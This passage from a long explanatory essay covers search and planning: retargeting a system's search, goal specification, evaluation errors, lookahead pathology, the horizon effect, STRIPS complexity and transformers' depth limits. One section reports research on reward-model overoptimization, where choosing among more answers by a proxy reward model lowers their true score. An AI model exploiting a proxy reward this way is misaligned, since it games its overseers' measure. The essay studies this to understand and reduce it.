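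Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about people. Shah did not expect that someone who fully understood an adult's brain, and could edit it, could easily retarget its search. Wentworth expected that they basically could, although the result would pursue its one target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human. As evidence, he cited the man with the varied job and said that people retarget themselves all the time. But he added that most people mostly "operate out of cache", relying on stored answers and habits, and that many are unsure what to aim their search at when pressed.

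The job example supports only part of Wentworth's claim. It shows that a person can take on a new task and plan for it, as the subroutine picture predicts. But the man presumably kept his own reasons for doing the work, such as his pay or his belief in the project, and accepted the subgoal of finding housing for thirteen people for those reasons. Success at such tasks is weak evidence that anyone could replace the outermost goal, as Wentworth's proposal requires. And if people act mostly from habit, changing the goal of their search might leave much of their behaviour unchanged.

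### What "any goal" cannot mean

No procedure accepts every goal, because someone has to be able to state the goal first. Suppose a goal for the robot is a set of rooms in which it may stop. With 80 rooms in the building, there are 2⁸⁰ such sets, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An entry that holds a single room number can express only 80 of them. A list of 80 yes-or-no answers, one for each room, can express any of them and is still manageable. For the 279 billion states of the five-parcel errand, the same kind of list would take up about 35 gigabytes. Most sets of states have no description much shorter than that, so the goals people can state in a sentence are a tiny and unusual fraction of the possible ones.

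A goal must also refer to things that the procedure represents. The robot can't plan to keep the parcel dry if its world model doesn't include water. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a critique of Wentworth's proposal, raises the possibility that a trained system has concepts for the things people care about, but only very fuzzy ones. A search aimed at such a concept might find plans that fit it but miss what the developers meant.

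Some goals are easy to state but have no solution, such as being in N32 and S32 at the same moment. The right response is to report that no plan exists. Other goals have a solution that nobody knows how to find in a reasonable time. Anyone can ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, and a computer can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. But if the primes are large and well chosen, no published method would let an ordinary computer find them within a human lifetime.

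## Judging candidates by standards that fit the problem

Factoring a 600-digit number has a perfect test of success, but a failed attempt gives no clue about where to look next. Suppose someone divides the number by a 300-digit guess and rounds down. Multiplying the result by the guess will reproduce roughly the first 300 digits of the original number. Almost any guess does this, so the match doesn't show that the guess is close to a factor.

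The goal specification only determines whether a finished plan succeeds, so a search depends on its evaluation to guide it while the plan is unfinished. When the goal changes, the search can keep using the old evaluation.

### A quiet route scored by length

People are working in N24 to N27, so the robot should now fetch the parcel from N32 without entering those rooms. The shortest route that does this crosses to the south row before N24 and back after N27, going through 14 doors instead of 12.

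Suppose a version of A* accepts this goal as a test on finished plans, but still ranks unfinished plans by the doors so far plus the straight-line distance. It first follows the direct route through all four occupied rooms to N32, then rejects that plan. Its scores don't penalize entering occupied rooms, so it works through the other short plans, many of which also enter them. It has to extend at least 92 plans before it returns a quiet one.

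If the score adds a penalty of ten doors for each occupied room, and the procedure drops later routes to a room it has already reached, it can finish after as few as 17. But with the old score, the first plan to reach N32 is the noisy one, so the procedure drops every quiet plan that gets there later and reports that no solution exists. Dropping later routes was safe when the aim was a short route, because the first route A* took to a room was also the best one. A designer who changes the goal has to find every part of the program that relies on the old standard.

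### Where evaluations come from

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, examines one new position in each round. It follows promising moves to that position, estimates how good it is, and includes the estimate in the average for every position along the way. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, list the usual sources of the estimate. If the game is over, the method uses the true result. Otherwise it can finish the game with random moves, apply a formula that a programmer wrote, or use a learned value function, typically a neural network trained to predict the result.

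Some of these sources take more work than others to adapt to a new goal. The true result and random playouts need only a new rule for what counts as success, since each playout ends in a finished game to which the rule can be applied. A hand-written formula or a value function predicts success at the old goal, so somebody has to rewrite the formula or retrain the function. But because the moves in a playout are random, playouts can overrate a position in which the opponent has one precise winning reply. Nguyen and Ramanujan describe earlier experiments which found that playouts tend to misjudge such traps in chess.

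*Searching for Search* points out that A* takes its target as a coordinate, while Monte Carlo tree search uses the evaluation function itself to define the target. Changing the target in Monte Carlo tree search therefore requires a new evaluation function, which may take as much work to write as the original program.

A general-purpose procedure would have to build a score for each new goal. This is easy for the quiet route, because it is clear from the goal what the score should penalise, but much harder for many goals in chess.

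### A chess program that has to lose

Consider a value function trained on games in which both players try to win. For a position s, it estimates

V(s) = P(win) − P(loss)

on the assumption that both sides continue to play as they did in training. This fixes the result it predicts and also the way each side will play from then on.

Suppose the program must now lose on purpose. Against an opponent who wants to win, reversing the sign of V works well. The program picks the moves with the lowest values, gives its pieces away and soon gets checkmated.

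The reversed score is a poor guide against an opponent who also wants to lose, because it rewards a program for giving away the pieces it needs to force its opponent to checkmate it. A player with only a king left can't force this. In chess puzzles called selfmates, White must force an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and usually needs many pieces to take away all of Black's other legal moves.

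The goal of winning without ever moving the queen causes a subtler problem. The program can easily leave its own queen moves out of its look-ahead, but V still scores the positions where the look-ahead stops as if the queen could move later. Suppose V gives one position 0.9 because of a coming queen attack and another 0.6 because of an extra rook. If the queen can't move, the first might really be worth 0.1 and the second 0.5, yet the program prefers the first. Searching more positions like these gives the program more chances to find one that V overrates. The program could do without V only if it searched to the end of the game, which would take far too much computation from most chess positions.

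### The best of a hundred candidates

An evaluation aimed at the right goal still has errors, and picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores happen to be too high. In a simple case, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Let X be a candidate's true value and Z the error in its score. X and Z are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The procedure has access only to the score S = X + Z. The variances add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

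Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the lowest and highest of 100 standard normal draws. By symmetry, the highest draw averages half that distance above the mean, or 2.51. The highest of 100 noisy scores therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55.

How much of that is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula which, when both means are zero, becomes

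E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When true value and error have equal variances, each makes up half of any score on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore 3.55 / 2 = 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 under perfect scoring.

Measured in search effort, the loss is larger than those two numbers suggest. A procedure with perfect scoring needs about 16 candidates to reach 1.77, while one with the noisy score needs about 3,000 to reach 2.51. More search still helps, but it is an inefficient substitute for a better evaluation. The procedure also becomes less likely to pick the best candidate as the number of candidates n grows. Gwern notes in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the chance that the top scorer on one measure is also the top scorer on a correlated measure approaches 1/n.

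*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect "regressional Goodhart" and the "optimizer's curse", and recommends a Bayesian correction, which adjusts each score for what is known about the errors. In the calculation above, this means halving every score. The procedure then no longer overestimates the winner, but it still picks the same candidate, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

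The correction can improve the choice itself when the errors have a recognisable pattern. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, true values again have a standard deviation of 1, but the error is equally likely to be +10 or −10. A candidate that scores 9.3 must then have a true value of −0.7 or 19.3. The second is practically impossible, so the candidate is slightly below average despite its high score. The correction removes nearly all the noise if the procedure has an accurate model of its own errors.

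### When more candidates make the choice worse

Independent normal errors are a mild case, since very large ones almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus some discrepancy. If the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail, so that extreme errors are less rare, maximising the measure can harm the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the damage grows as the tail of the errors becomes heavier relative to that of the true values. Further selection first becomes useless and then, with still heavier tails, lowers the expected true value.

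A small change to the calculation can produce such a fall. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 100 to its score. Among 100 candidates, usually none triggers the bug, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.6. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, in which case one of these wins regardless of its true value. The winner's expected true value drops to just under 1.0, although the procedure has done ten times as much work.

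Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind with language models. They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote n answers to a prompt, a smaller reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the team checked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored that answer.

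As n grew, the judge's score first rose and then fell. The team described it with the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how strongly the selection changes the answers, while α and β depend on the imitating model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. If the errors were independent and normal, the true score would never fall, so they conclude that there must be another cause, such as errors with a different distribution. The judge in these experiments was a network, so the results don't show how many answers it would take before real human approval started to fall.

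### Looking further ahead in games

A chess program that looks several moves ahead usually combines its many estimates by minimax. It evaluates the positions at the end of the look-ahead and works backwards, choosing the move with the highest value at its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the move with the lowest. Taking the maximum tends to favour positions that the evaluation overrates, and taking the minimum tends to favour those it underrates, so the selection effect can occur at every level.

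Searching deeper can make a program's decisions worse. Nau (1980) proved this for an infinite class of game trees in *Pathology on Game Trees*, although nearly everyone in the field had long believed that looking further ahead improved decisions. In these trees, as the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the probability of a correct decision approaches that of a random choice. The proof assumes that the evaluation has finitely many possible values and that its errors are independent. At greater depths, all the available moves are more likely to receive the same value, and then the program can only choose at random.

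In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau found the same behaviour in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each with a random 0 or 1. One player splits the board vertically and discards one half, the other splits what remains horizontally and discards one half, and they alternate until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if that square is a 1. The obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the 1s still on the board.

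Nau compared this with an "incremental" game that has the same moves and the same evaluation but fills the board differently. Each possible move has a random value of +1 or −1. A final square is a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that branch off late share most of their moves, so they tend to be about equally strong. The table gives the share of correct decisions 14 moves before the end, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses.

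| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 94.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks 12 moves ahead decides no better than chance. Looking 13 moves ahead makes it infallible, because the number of 1s determines the winner when one move is left. The count also becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, so the program that looks 12 moves ahead uses better estimates than one that looks fewer moves ahead, but makes worse decisions.

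Nau suggested that chess and draughts mostly avoid this problem because they resemble the incremental game. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, so a single wrong estimate among them is less likely to change the decision. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested another explanation by running a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program worse when the function recognised wins only at the last level of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. Checkmate can also occur early in chess, which gives the search some exact results among its estimates.

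However, in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found situations where looking ahead does harm in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the evaluation has only a few possible values. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) considers the problem in route finding and proposes that the program adjust its look-ahead as it runs.

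Monte Carlo tree search averages its estimates instead of taking maxima and minima, but Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that it can also get worse with more search, even with a perfect evaluation. Their theorem applies only if the setting that controls how widely the search explores is very large. For a search of 1,000 positions it would have to be about 8,500, while programmers usually choose a value near 1. In their experiments, which are more relevant to practice, more search also made results worse in a range of artificial games.

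### Adding an outside judge

When a system produces candidates but judges them badly, a developer can add an external evaluator. Tang (2026) did this in *Generalization or Memorization?* with RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. The test was to find the right move in 600 positions from 300 chess puzzles, each with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves.

Each proposed move had to be legal and had to improve the position as evaluated by the chess program Stockfish, for example from mate in three to mate in two. If a move failed either check, the model received an explanation and a list of legal moves. It could make up to ten attempts per position.

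| Model | One try | Any of ten tries correct | Up to ten tries with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

Tang attributes RedPajama's gain to the feedback from the verifier. The middle column helps separate the effect of feedback from that of judging, because counting a position as solved if any of ten tries is correct is equivalent to letting a perfect judge choose among them. For RedPajama, this added less than one percentage point, since even a perfect judge can't choose a good move that the model never generates. Almost all of the gain came from the feedback, which changed the moves the model generated. The share of positions in which it produced at least one legal move rose from 50.8 per cent with ten plain tries to 95.3 per cent with feedback.

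The list may account for much of this. Tang's two example positions have 50 and 33 legal moves. If only one move is right, ten different random guesses from a complete list would find it 20 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively. Tang didn't test random guessing, so the 21.2 per cent result is no evidence that the model used the feedback to think about chess.

ChessGPT-Base is a version of RedPajama that other researchers had trained on chess material. It often proposed a good move without help, and a perfect evaluator more than doubled its accuracy. This result is a better measure of how much accuracy a model loses without an evaluator. But the feedback loop did much worse than ten independent tries, perhaps because the added text was unlike the model's training data.

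In all these tests, the judge could already solve the puzzles. Stockfish found the right move in nearly every position, so a user who wanted only the answer wouldn't have needed the language model. Most problems have no such judge, so developers train a network to judge the candidates.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested trained judges of this kind, called verifiers, on school-level and competition mathematics. A language model wrote solutions step by step, and the verifier's scores determined which partial solutions the model continued. The paper compared this method with repeated sampling, in which the model simply writes several complete solutions.

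With one sample, the verifier helped. As the number of samples grew, repeated sampling improved faster and eventually overtook the guided search on both kinds of problem. In one setting this happened at four samples, and by 32 the guided search was about 20 per cent behind. Generating more candidates for the verifier to choose from didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. A likely reason is that when the verifier gives a correct partial solution a low score, the search discards every complete solution that would have followed from it, whereas repeated sampling finishes every solution it starts. At 32 samples, the guided search fell further behind on problems that differed from the training data.

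## Looking as far ahead as the problem requires

If a procedure could score every state perfectly, it would only have to look one step ahead and choose the action that leads to the best-scoring state. Most scores contain errors, so procedures look further ahead, but many can't look beyond a fixed number of steps. How much this limit hurts performance depends on the problem, because some very long plans require no looking ahead.

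### Long plans that need no search

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The player has to move all the smaller discs to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them again onto the largest. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves.

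A player who knows the rule finds these moves without searching. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. A player using breadth-first search would have to examine nearly all of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to place ten discs on the pegs.

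The moves can even be worked out in any order, because the disc that moves on turn t depends only on how many times t can be divided evenly by 2. The tenth and largest disc moves on turn 512, which is 2⁹, and the smallest moves on turn 513. With enough processors, a computer could work out all 1,023 turns at once. The number of serial steps in a computation is the length of its longest chain of calculations in which each needs the previous result. That number is small here, even though the plan is long.

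A chess player asked for the first move of a forced mate in three has to give only one move, but may need to look five half-moves ahead to find it. A half-move is one player's turn.

*Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* describes a class of planning problems that resemble the Tower of Hanoi. A planner can solve them in time polynomial in the sizes of the problem and the plan. It can usually output the start of a plan before working out the rest, so most of the time goes into writing out the plan.

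### Stopping at a fixed depth

Depth-limited search is depth-first search that turns back after a set number of steps. It is incomplete because it misses any plan longer than its limit. With a limit of ten doors, the parcel robot goes through 88,572 plans and finds none that reaches N32, which is twelve doors away. It can truthfully report that no plan of ten doors or fewer exists, but a user would be wrong to conclude that no plan exists.

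Korf (1985) points out in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* that a limit can also be too high. There are about 3.5 billion plans of twenty doors, compared with 531,441 of twelve. And if the robot always tries the western door first, the first plan it finds within a limit of twenty goes four rooms west and then sixteen east, using all twenty doors.

Since nobody usually knows the right limit in advance, Korf recommended iterative deepening. Programmers had already used it in chess, and Korf showed that it was useful for search in general. He also calculated an upper bound on the work it repeats. Only the last run generates the bᵈ plans of full length, the last two generate those that are one step shorter, and so on, for a total of

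bᵈ + 2bᵈ⁻¹ + 3bᵈ⁻² + … < bᵈ / (1 − 1/b)²

Repetition multiplies the total work by at most 2.25 when each room has three doors, and by about 1.06 when each chess position has 35 moves. Korf also proved that no blind search of a tree can avoid the bᵈ growth, because any full-length plan it skipped might be the only solution.

Korf's version of A* applies the same idea, but limits the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, rather than the depth. If a run fails, the next one uses the lowest total that exceeded the old limit as its new limit. This method still guarantees a lowest-cost plan, as long as the estimate is never too high, and it needs far less memory than ordinary A*.

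Korf tested both on 100 random starting positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. The new version solved them all in a median of 30 minutes, with solutions averaging 53 moves. Ordinary A* solved none, because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 positions.

Iterative deepening finds a solution if one exists, but it needs an upper bound on the depth to establish that none exists. In the robot's eighty-room building, that bound is 79 steps, because a shortest plan never enters a room twice.

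### The horizon effect

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Berliner identified and named the horizon effect, an error that occurs when a chess program stops looking ahead before the end of the game. The program makes delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth, where the loss no longer affects the score. In 1992, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki).

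ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture a white bishop, but a program that looks three half-moves ahead can go wrong.

In a simplified version, Black can capture White's bishop next turn and White can't save it. White's program looks three half-moves ahead and counts a bishop as 3 points and a pawn as 1. If it makes a quiet move, Black takes the bishop, for a score of −3. If it instead offers a pawn in a way that Black has to deal with at once, Black spends the turn capturing the pawn, and the search stops with the bishop still on the board, for a score of −1. So the program gives up the pawn. On the next turn it faces the same choice and gives up a second one. When it has no more pawns to offer, it loses the bishop too and is down 5 points instead of 3.

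Searching five half-moves ahead doesn't help. The program finds that sacrificing one pawn won't save the bishop, but sacrificing two delays the loss until after the search stops, and losing two pawns (−2) scores better than losing the bishop (−3). It must search seven half-moves ahead to find that both sacrifices are useless. The material count is correct for every position the program evaluates, so the error comes from where the search stops. Berliner blamed the interaction between the evaluation and the rule for ending the search.

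### How hard planning is in general

In the building, 79 steps is a safe upper limit. For planning problems in general, the corresponding limit can be astronomically high.

Researchers often study planning in a notation called STRIPS, where a state is a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. According to lecture slides from the University of Basel, planning time is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of facts, since n facts give 2ⁿ states.

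The shortest plan can be nearly as long as that number. Suppose a row of n switches starts with all of them off, and the goal is to have them all on. The player can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. At most one action is possible at any time, so there is nothing to search, but the switches count upwards in binary and need 2ⁿ − 1 actions. Ten switches take 1,023 actions, like the ten discs. Fifty take more than a quadrillion, although a description of the problem would fit on a page or two.

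*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the planning problem is in PSPACE and that every other PSPACE problem can be efficiently translated into it.

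*Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) shows how to describe any simple computer with limited memory as a planning problem. The facts record the machine's internal state, its position on the tape and the symbol in each cell. Each action carries out one step of the program, and the goal is for the machine to output yes. A plan exists exactly when the machine would do so.

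Planning needs only polynomial memory. Suppose a problem has fifty true-or-false facts. If a plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps. A procedure can try every state as a halfway point and check whether each half can be done in 2⁴⁹ steps, splitting each half in the same way. After fifty splits, it only has to check single steps. At any moment it stores just a few states for each level of splitting, which takes about a kilobyte, but it would take far too long to be practical.

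Planning is in NP if plans are limited to a polynomial number of steps. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time, and for planning the obvious proof is the plan itself. For each action, the computer checks the preconditions and updates the facts, and at the end it tests the goal. Without a limit, the plan might have a quadrillion steps, as it does for the switches, and even reading it would take too long. Most computer scientists believe that NP is smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

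Problems with short plans can still be hard. For example, a puzzle might have 100 true-or-false variables and 400 conditions, such as "A or not B or C". As a planning problem, it needs one action to set each variable and one to check each condition, so 500 steps are enough. But the 100 settings must together satisfy every condition, and no known method quickly finds a combination that does so for all such puzzles.

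Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). With one of each, nobody knows whether the problem is in NP. It would be if every solvable instance had a short plan, and Edelkamp and colleagues tested small cases by computer to see whether that is likely. Finding the shortest or lowest-cost plan is also PSPACE-complete, as *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* notes.

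These are worst-case results. They show that, unless PSPACE turns out to be much easier than expected, no method is fast on every planning problem, but most errands don't resemble a computer running a long program. They also show that no fixed look-ahead is enough for every problem.

### Serial steps in a neural network

Iterative deepening works because a program can run its loop again with a higher limit. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can't do this within a single forward pass. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel. Because each layer uses the results of the one before, the number of layers limits how many calculations can depend on one another in sequence. Making the layers wider allows more parallel calculation but doesn't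 raise that limit.

A chain of thought lets a model carry out more sequential computation than a single forward pass allows. After each pass the model writes a token, which enters the next pass at the first layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 60,000 layers of dependent computation. The written tokens are essential because they are the only way to return results to the first layer. The model also keeps internal results from earlier positions, but each layer can use only those from the layer below.

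### How many steps models plan without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far models can look ahead within one forward pass. They used star graphs, which have a central node and several branches of equal length. The model receives a shuffled list of the links and the names of the central node and a target at the end of one branch. It must answer immediately with the first node on the way to the target.

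All the branches look alike from the centre, so a model that can't connect the target to the centre has to guess, and it is less likely to guess correctly when there are more branches. The most efficient way to solve the puzzle is to start at the target and follow the links back to the centre, which takes more steps when the branches are longer.

Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single branch length, and only on the final answer. They counted a length as solved if the model clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

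| Model | Preparation | Longest branch solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Further training on the task | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters and the Qwen models have 7 to 32 billion, but the increase in size added at most two steps. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers didn't help it reach four steps.

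Increasing model size helped much more with the number of branches than with the number of steps. At three steps, the small transformer solved graphs with up to five branches but failed with ten, where it didn't even learn to name a neighbour of the central node. The larger models had no trouble with ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes, which have 31 nodes, but failed on graphs with two branches of six, which have only 13. So the number of steps was a greater obstacle than the size of the graph.

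The exact limits are less certain than they appear in the table. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten, so luck in training seems to play a part. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples. Without solved examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 counts as failing at six steps, but it did better than guessing for every number of branches. With ten branches, it got 25 out of 100 answers right, compared with about 10 expected from guessing and 26 needed to pass.

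The models could also carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on six-step graphs, it never did better than guessing. But models that had learned on five-step graphs beat chance on graphs of up to eight steps, and one passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o. When these models failed, they often named a later node on the correct branch, as if they had traced the path back from the target and stopped too soon.

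Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. A model gets no credit for tracing four steps out of six, so it can't learn from partial success. They cite Saparov and colleagues, who found that small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long searches managed at least 15 steps in a forward pass.

Writing out the steps removed the problem almost entirely. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen language models to list the nodes from the target back to the centre. After about 20 training updates, they were nearly perfect even at 20 steps. The training also showed the models which method to use, so the improvement comes partly from that instruction and partly from the extra serial steps.

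### How far a fixed number of layers could see

Following links one at a time takes one serial step per link, but merging lists of nearby rooms is faster. Suppose each room in the robot's building has a list of the rooms within one link. Merging that list with the lists of the rooms on it gives all the rooms within two links. Repeating this for every room doubles the distance each round, to four links, then eight.

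Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, use this doubling to construct a transformer that looks ahead before each move of a depth-first search. The first layer records the two ends of every link, and the second finds the nodes within one step. Each further layer except the last doubles the distance. The last layer checks which of the next nodes can reach the target within that distance. Including the move to that next node, a network with k layers has a look-ahead of

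L = 1 + 2^(k − 3)

for any k of at least 3. That is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. With eight layers, the number in the small transformer that learned only three steps, it is 33.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Their conditions also differ from those in ordinary language models in several ways. Every position must be able to read every other, whereas in a language model each position normally reads only what comes before. If the link from N20 to N21 came earlier in the prompt than the link from N21 to N22, the entry for N20 couldn't use the later link. The layers must also be wide enough to hold several numbers for each node in the graph.

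The numbers have to be very precise because the network stores a count of the routes between each pair of nodes, rather than a simple yes or no, and these counts can roughly square at each doubling. For a graph of eighty nodes, the proof's upper bound on the counts is about 100 bits long with six layers and about 1,740 bits long with ten. Language models typically calculate with 16 bits or fewer. The real counts may be well below the bound, and a different construction might avoid storing counts.

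The test also doesn't find the shortest route. If several next nodes can reach the target within the look-ahead, the network takes the one with the lowest number. On the parcel errand, this can make the look-ahead useless. Suppose the rooms are numbered from the west in the order N1, S1, N2, S2 and so on. A seven-layer network looks 17 steps ahead, so at N20 the test detects that the parcel is within reach through all three doors, and the network takes the western door because it leads to the lowest-numbered room. It keeps going west until the test fails, then continues by ordinary depth-first search and reaches N32 after 62 doors, just like the blind search that avoids repeated rooms.

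Ma and Sojoudi recognise this problem and analyse a stronger rule that always picks the nearest suitable node. With a look-ahead of 17, that rule would take the robot to N32 in 12 doors. They don't claim that their construction can follow this rule.

The formula allows eight layers to look much more than eight steps ahead, at least with very precise numbers. In the star-graph experiments, ordinary training that rewarded only the final answer achieved little of that look-ahead.

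### Losing branches along the way

A model that writes a long chain of thought has many more serial steps available, but it can still miss the solution if it forgets part of the search. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, describe this with a simple model. A solver explores a tree in which every node has two children, and the solutions are m of the leaves at depth d. At each decision the solver may overlook a child and everything below it. If q is the probability of keeping the child that leads to a particular solution, the chance of finding at least one solution is

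P = 1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m

With a single solution, the solver succeeds with probability q^(d − 1), because it has to keep the right child every time. At q = 0.95, it succeeds 63 per cent of the time at depth 10 and 8 per cent at depth 50. With four solutions, these rates rise to 98 and 29 per cent. Lu and colleagues warn that a solver like this can look almost perfect on shallow tests with several solutions and then fail on deeper ones.

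The formula treats the solutions as independent, although solutions in a tree share branches. If the solver overlooks a child near the top, it may lose all four solutions at once. The effect depends on where the solutions are. The table assumes that the solver never overlooks both children of the same node and, like the formula, counts d − 1 risky decisions on the way to each solution.

| Solutions | Success at depth 10 | Success at depth 50 |
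| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 63% | 8% |
| Four, by the formula | 98% | 29% |
| Four, spread as widely as possible | 98% | 29% |
| Four, side by side | 70% | 9% |

If the four solutions are far apart, they separate after two decisions, and treating them as independent is a good approximation. If they are side by side, they share all but the last two decisions, and having four is hardly better than having one.

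Lu and colleagues define 1 − q as the chance that the solver omits one of the two children. If it is equally likely to omit either child, half of the omissions don't affect a given solution. An omission rate of 5 per cent would then mean a 97.5 per cent chance of keeping the child that leads to the solution, and the chance of success with one solution would be 80 per cent at depth 10 and 29 per cent at depth 50. Success would still decline exponentially with depth, but at about half the rate.

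In this model, mistakes are also assumed to be unrelated and equally likely at every depth, and the solver never returns to a branch it has overlooked. If mistakes really are random, about 36 independent attempts would raise the chance of success at depth 50 from 8 per cent to 95 per cent. Repeating the search doesn't help if the solver overlooks the same kind of branch each time.

Finally, the formula allows the solver enough time to search the entire tree. Lu and colleagues suggest a budget of more than d × 2ᵈ steps, which is 10,240 at depth 10 and about 56 quadrillion at depth 50. At depth 50, a blind solver would run out of time long before a few lost branches made any difference. The 8 per cent figure matters more for a solver that has good estimates and follows only a few branches, because missing one promising branch can decide the result.

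### What the reasoning traces showed

Lu and colleagues also examined how six language models search in practice. They gave the models tasks such as counting islands on a grid or combining four numbers to make 24, and told them to write each step in a fixed format so that a program could check it. The models skipped parts of the search, returned to the wrong point after a dead end and repeated work.

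With the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B looped about 90 times until it reached its token limit.

The team measured how much of a search the models covered by asking them to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. Eight items in four matching pairs have 2,520 such orderings. All six models, including OpenAI's o3, eventually missed more orderings as the total grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. This test avoids the problem of shared branches, because a solver that keeps each needed branch with probability q finds the same share of solutions on average whether or not they lie close together. Ordering eight items involves seven real choices, so for q = 0.95 this simple model predicts that the solver will find about 70 per cent of the orderings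 on average.

The audit covers models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may well lose fewer branches. The twenty-step paths that models wrote for Xu and colleagues in 2026 don't show whether they do, because there is only one way back from the end of a branch to the centre, so a model following it has no alternatives to keep track of.

Ma and Sojoudi's work is more relevant because their depth-first search has to track which nodes it has visited. They give a two-layer transformer that does this by adding and subtracting scores. Nodes reachable from the current one gain points, and those already in the written trace lose them. The node the search came from gets a smaller score. The network therefore picks an unvisited node if there is one and otherwise goes back.

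The paper also proves that training can produce this behaviour, but the proof assumes a first layer fixed in advance, carefully chosen starting values and specially designed examples. After enough training in a simulation with 16 nodes, the network chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations tested, which came from 300 random graphs. Elsewhere the paper suggests that the proof also covers the deeper look-ahead networks, but it applies only to the two-layer one. The result shows that a transformer can learn to search a small graph without losing branches when its training examples demonstrate how.

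## Working in domains it was not built for

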